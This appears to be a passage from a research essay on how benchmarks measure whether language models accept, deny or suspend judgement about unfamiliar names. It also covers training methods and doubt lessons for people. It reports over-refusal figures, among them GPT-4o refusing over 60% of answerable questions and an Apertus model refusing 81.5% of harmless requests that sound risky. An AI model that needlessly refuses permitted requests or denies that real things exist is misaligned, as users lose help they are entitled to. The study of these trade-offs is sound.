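Many tests score denial and suspended judgement the same way. *AbstentionBench*, for example, counts "Leopards don't have wings" as abstention when a question assumes that leopards have wings. By the same rule, a model would get credit for abstaining if it denied that the Tarnwell 3 exists.

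Some tests contain only questions that a model should decline, such as the 100-question stress test in *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026). A reply counts as correct if it begins with the word "ABSTAIN", so a program that printed this word every time would score 100%. The paper also reports a 50-question test that includes answerable questions. With the paper's method, GPT-4o declined 10% of the answerable ones.

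Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, show how to avoid both problems. They altered questions and passages, sometimes slightly enough that a model should still answer and sometimes so badly that it should refuse. A model that refused also had to choose a code for the reason. Choosing the code for missing information is close to suspending judgement, and choosing the code for a false premise is close to denying the claim.

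GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. A test of refusals alone would have missed the second error and made the model look excellent. GPT-4o also chose the right reason for refusing only 54.1% of the time. The reasons concern what a passage contains or contradicts, so the test doesn't show how a model would treat an unfamiliar name without a passage.

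The second flaw is that PhantomBench and HALOGEN label a thing "nonexistent" when they find no record of it, so some of their "invented" things may be real.

Such mistakes favour models that deny everything. Suppose 20 of 1,000 names labelled as invented belong to real things. A perfect model would accept those 20 and get a false validation rate of 2%, while a model that denied every name would get 0%. Label errors also matter more as models improve. Mislabelling about 2% of names will rarely change which model scores better if their measured rates are 30% and 20%, but it easily could if the rates are 3% and 2%.

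Testers can reduce these errors by choosing kinds of things that have a complete register, such as public npm packages. For lamps, which have no such register, they can search widely and have people check any name that several models claim to know, since the models may be right.

### A test for both errors

A better test would use four groups of names. The groups should match as closely as possible, with the same kinds of things, similar-looking names and identical questions.

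| Group | Example | Right answer from memory | Right answer with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | The Tarnwell 2 | Accept | Accept |
| Rare | A lamp with one old product page | Accept or suspend | Accept |
| Newer than the training data | The Tarnwell 3 | Suspend | Accept |
| Invented | The Corrick 5 | Suspend | Suspend, or deny if a complete list rules it out |

The last column applies only if the search tool works and can find the real lamps. The table covers only lamps, so it leaves out invented things that a model can reject from memory, such as the country of Veldria. The test should also include a few of these, to catch a model that suspends judgement on everything.

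Testers should ask about each name directly ("Is there a lamp called the Corrick 5?") and with a question that assumes the thing exists ("How long does the Corrick 5's battery last?"), each with and without search. With 100 names in each group, this makes 1,600 replies per model. If a model's true error rate in one group is 10%, chance will typically move the measured rate by about 3 percentage points, so detecting small differences between models would require more names.

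The grader should label each reply as accepting, denying or suspending judgement, with a fourth label for replies that do more than one. People should check a sample of the labels, because automatic graders make many mistakes. The grader in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human judgements 88% of the time, and the program that sorted replies in *KGHaluBench* agreed with them 79% of the time.

The next table uses made-up results to show why the three answers need separate counts. Both models answer direct questions without search. Each cell gives the percentages of names that a model accepts, denies and suspends judgement on.

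| Group | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | 95 / 2 / 3 | 95 / 0 / 5 |
| Rare | 30 / 60 / 10 | 30 / 3 / 67 |
| Newer than the training data | 4 / 90 / 6 | 4 / 2 / 94 |
| Invented | 4 / 90 / 6 | 4 / 2 / 94 |

A test that counted denial and suspension together would give these models the same scores in every group. But model C tells users that 60% of the rare lamps and 90% of the new ones don't exist, while model D almost never makes this mistake.

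If testers want a single score, they can apply the penalties from the lamp example, 19 for a false validation and 4 for a false denial. They should weight each group of names by how often users ask about it. Suppose nine in ten of the names a model can't know belong to new products and the rest are invented. On those names, model C would average −3.19 points per question and model D −0.11.

Testers can also check the test itself by comparing the last two groups. Without search, a model should accept both equally often. If it accepts many more of the new products, the invented names may look artificial, or the model's training data may end later than its developer believes. Testers should fix the problem before they trust the other results.

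They should also keep the invented names private. Once a list of them is online, a model with search may find the Corrick 5 on it and deny that the product exists for that reason alone. Jackson and colleagues published only a tenth of their questions for a similar reason, to keep the rest out of models' training data. It is safer to invent new names for every run and check them again on the day of the test, in case a real product now has one of them.

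### Training models to decline

Training can go wrong in the same way as testing. Suppose a developer asks a model without search about unfamiliar product names and rewards its answers using the lamp scoring. If all the names are invented, the model earns a point for every denial and learns to deny. If half of them belong to real products newer than its training data, denying loses 1.5 points on average, accepting loses 9, and suspending judgement loses nothing. The developer can therefore teach the model to suspend judgement by including such products.

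Some kinds of training make models less likely to abstain. In *AbstentionBench*, two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often on average than the models they came from. They often made up the missing information and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer reasoning models may do better.

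Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) developed a method called CASAL that makes use of a model's internal signals about what it knows. It has three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model each question ten times. They label the question "known" if at least seven answers are right and "unknown" if at least seven are wrong, and leave out the rest.
2. They record the activity in one of the model's layers and find the average difference between known and unknown questions. They then calculate what the activity would be if the known questions looked more "known" and the unknown ones more "unknown".
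3. They train that layer to produce the adjusted activity by itself.

After this training, the model is more likely to decline questions it can't answer. CASAL reduced hallucinations on short factual questions by about 30–40%. It matched methods that used 12,800 training examples with as few as 640.

The researchers also checked the questions that the model could answer. On one set, EntityQA, the share of these it refused fell from 8.9% to 6.8%, whereas a standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raised it to 17.7%. The model therefore discriminated better, declining more of the questions it couldn't answer without declining more of those it could. The results were weaker on another set, PopQA, where refusals rose slightly and accuracy on known questions fell from 91.1% to 85.1%.

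CASAL sharpens only the model's recognition signal, which still can't tell a new lamp from an invented one.

Such progress can be uneven, as it was for Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities and a national computing centre. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares versions 1.0 and 1.5 on Bang and colleagues' HalluLens benchmark, using a different grading model. The figures are percentages.

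| | 8B model, 1.0 → 1.5 | 70B model, 1.0 → 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained on fabricated names | 27.0 → 87.1 | 61.5 → 87.9 |
| Abstained on mixed names | 18.5 → 38.2 | 15.7 → 29.0 |
| Short questions about real things: wrong | 71.9 → 71.5 | 54.0 → 59.6 |
| Short questions about real things: right | 18.8 → 15.2 | 27.4 → 23.3 |
| Short questions about real things: refused | 9.4 → 13.3 | 18.7 → 17.1 |
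| Abstained on long answers about real things | 1.9 → 27.1 | 5.2 → 10.6 |

Both models became much better at declining to describe fabricated names, but they still accepted most of the mixed names, which combine parts of real ones. A model that has learned to reject one kind of invented name may not reject another, so testers should include kinds that the developer didn't use in training.

On short questions about real things, the smaller model gave about as many wrong answers as before, and the larger one gave more. Declining to describe an invented shop and declining to guess a real person's birthday seem to be partly separate skills.

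The last row suggests that part of the improvement on fabricated names is bias. When asked to write at length about real things, the smaller model abstained 27.1% of the time, up from 1.9%. Counting every reply that isn't an abstention as "real", one can roughly estimate discrimination and bias by comparing the long answers with the replies about fabricated names. The smaller model's discrimination rises only from about 1.5 to 1.7, while its bias changes a great deal. The larger model's discrimination rises from about 1.9 to 2.4, a more convincing improvement. These estimates are rough because the two tasks use different questions. A direct comparison would need questions about rare and new things, worded the same way as those about fabricated ones.

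The Apertus models also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. On a difficult set of such requests, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 81.5% in the final version. Some of the requests deserved a refusal, and refusing for safety is different from declining to answer because the model doesn't know. But Xu and colleagues say they have not yet solved the problem of reducing wrong answers without increasing needless refusals.

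*I-CALM* (2026) describes several other approaches that researchers have tried, including reinforcement learning and a special symbol that a model can produce to abstain. Developers of the largest models can also change how often those models guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at maximum effort, compared with 92% for the model before it, while its accuracy rose only modestly. The newer model clearly guessed less often when it didn't know the answer, but the test doesn't measure whether it also denies new things more often.

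### Teaching people to doubt

People who learn to be suspicious of false news can become suspicious of true news too. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier signal-detection analysis of games that teach players to spot misinformation. The analysis found that players became more sceptical without getting better at telling true news from false.

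Guo and colleagues tried a different lesson. They analysed 214,646 claims that fact-checkers had examined and listed the recurring persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority. They then gave readers this list and a reminder that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false.

They first tested language models on claims about events that happened after the models' training data ended. The models role-played American adults and rated how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7. Discernment was the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones.

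With the list alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash became more distrustful. On claims it had no factual basis for judging, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 but its rating of false ones did not, so its discernment halved from 0.88 to 0.44. Adding the reminder raised discernment to 1.96. A warning about how false claims look can make a model reject true ones unless the model is also told that true claims can look the same.

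For GPT-4o mini, the list and the reminder together raised discernment (the gap between average ratings for true and false claims) from 0.77 to 2.06 over all claims. Ratings rose for true claims and fell for false ones. The reminder's own contribution is less clear. Adding it to the list widened the gap from 1.61 to 2.06, but AUC was about the same with the reminder (81.2%) as with the list alone (81.8%), so the model used more of the scale without ranking the claims any better.

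The effects on people were much smaller. In an experiment with 749 American adults, the full lesson raised discernment by 0.23 points compared with no lesson, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. On claims about unfamiliar topics, the gain was 0.42 points and barely statistically significant. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in every group, so the lesson did not make people more distrustful in general. Language models wrote all the false claims, and the lesson may work differently on falsehoods that people write.
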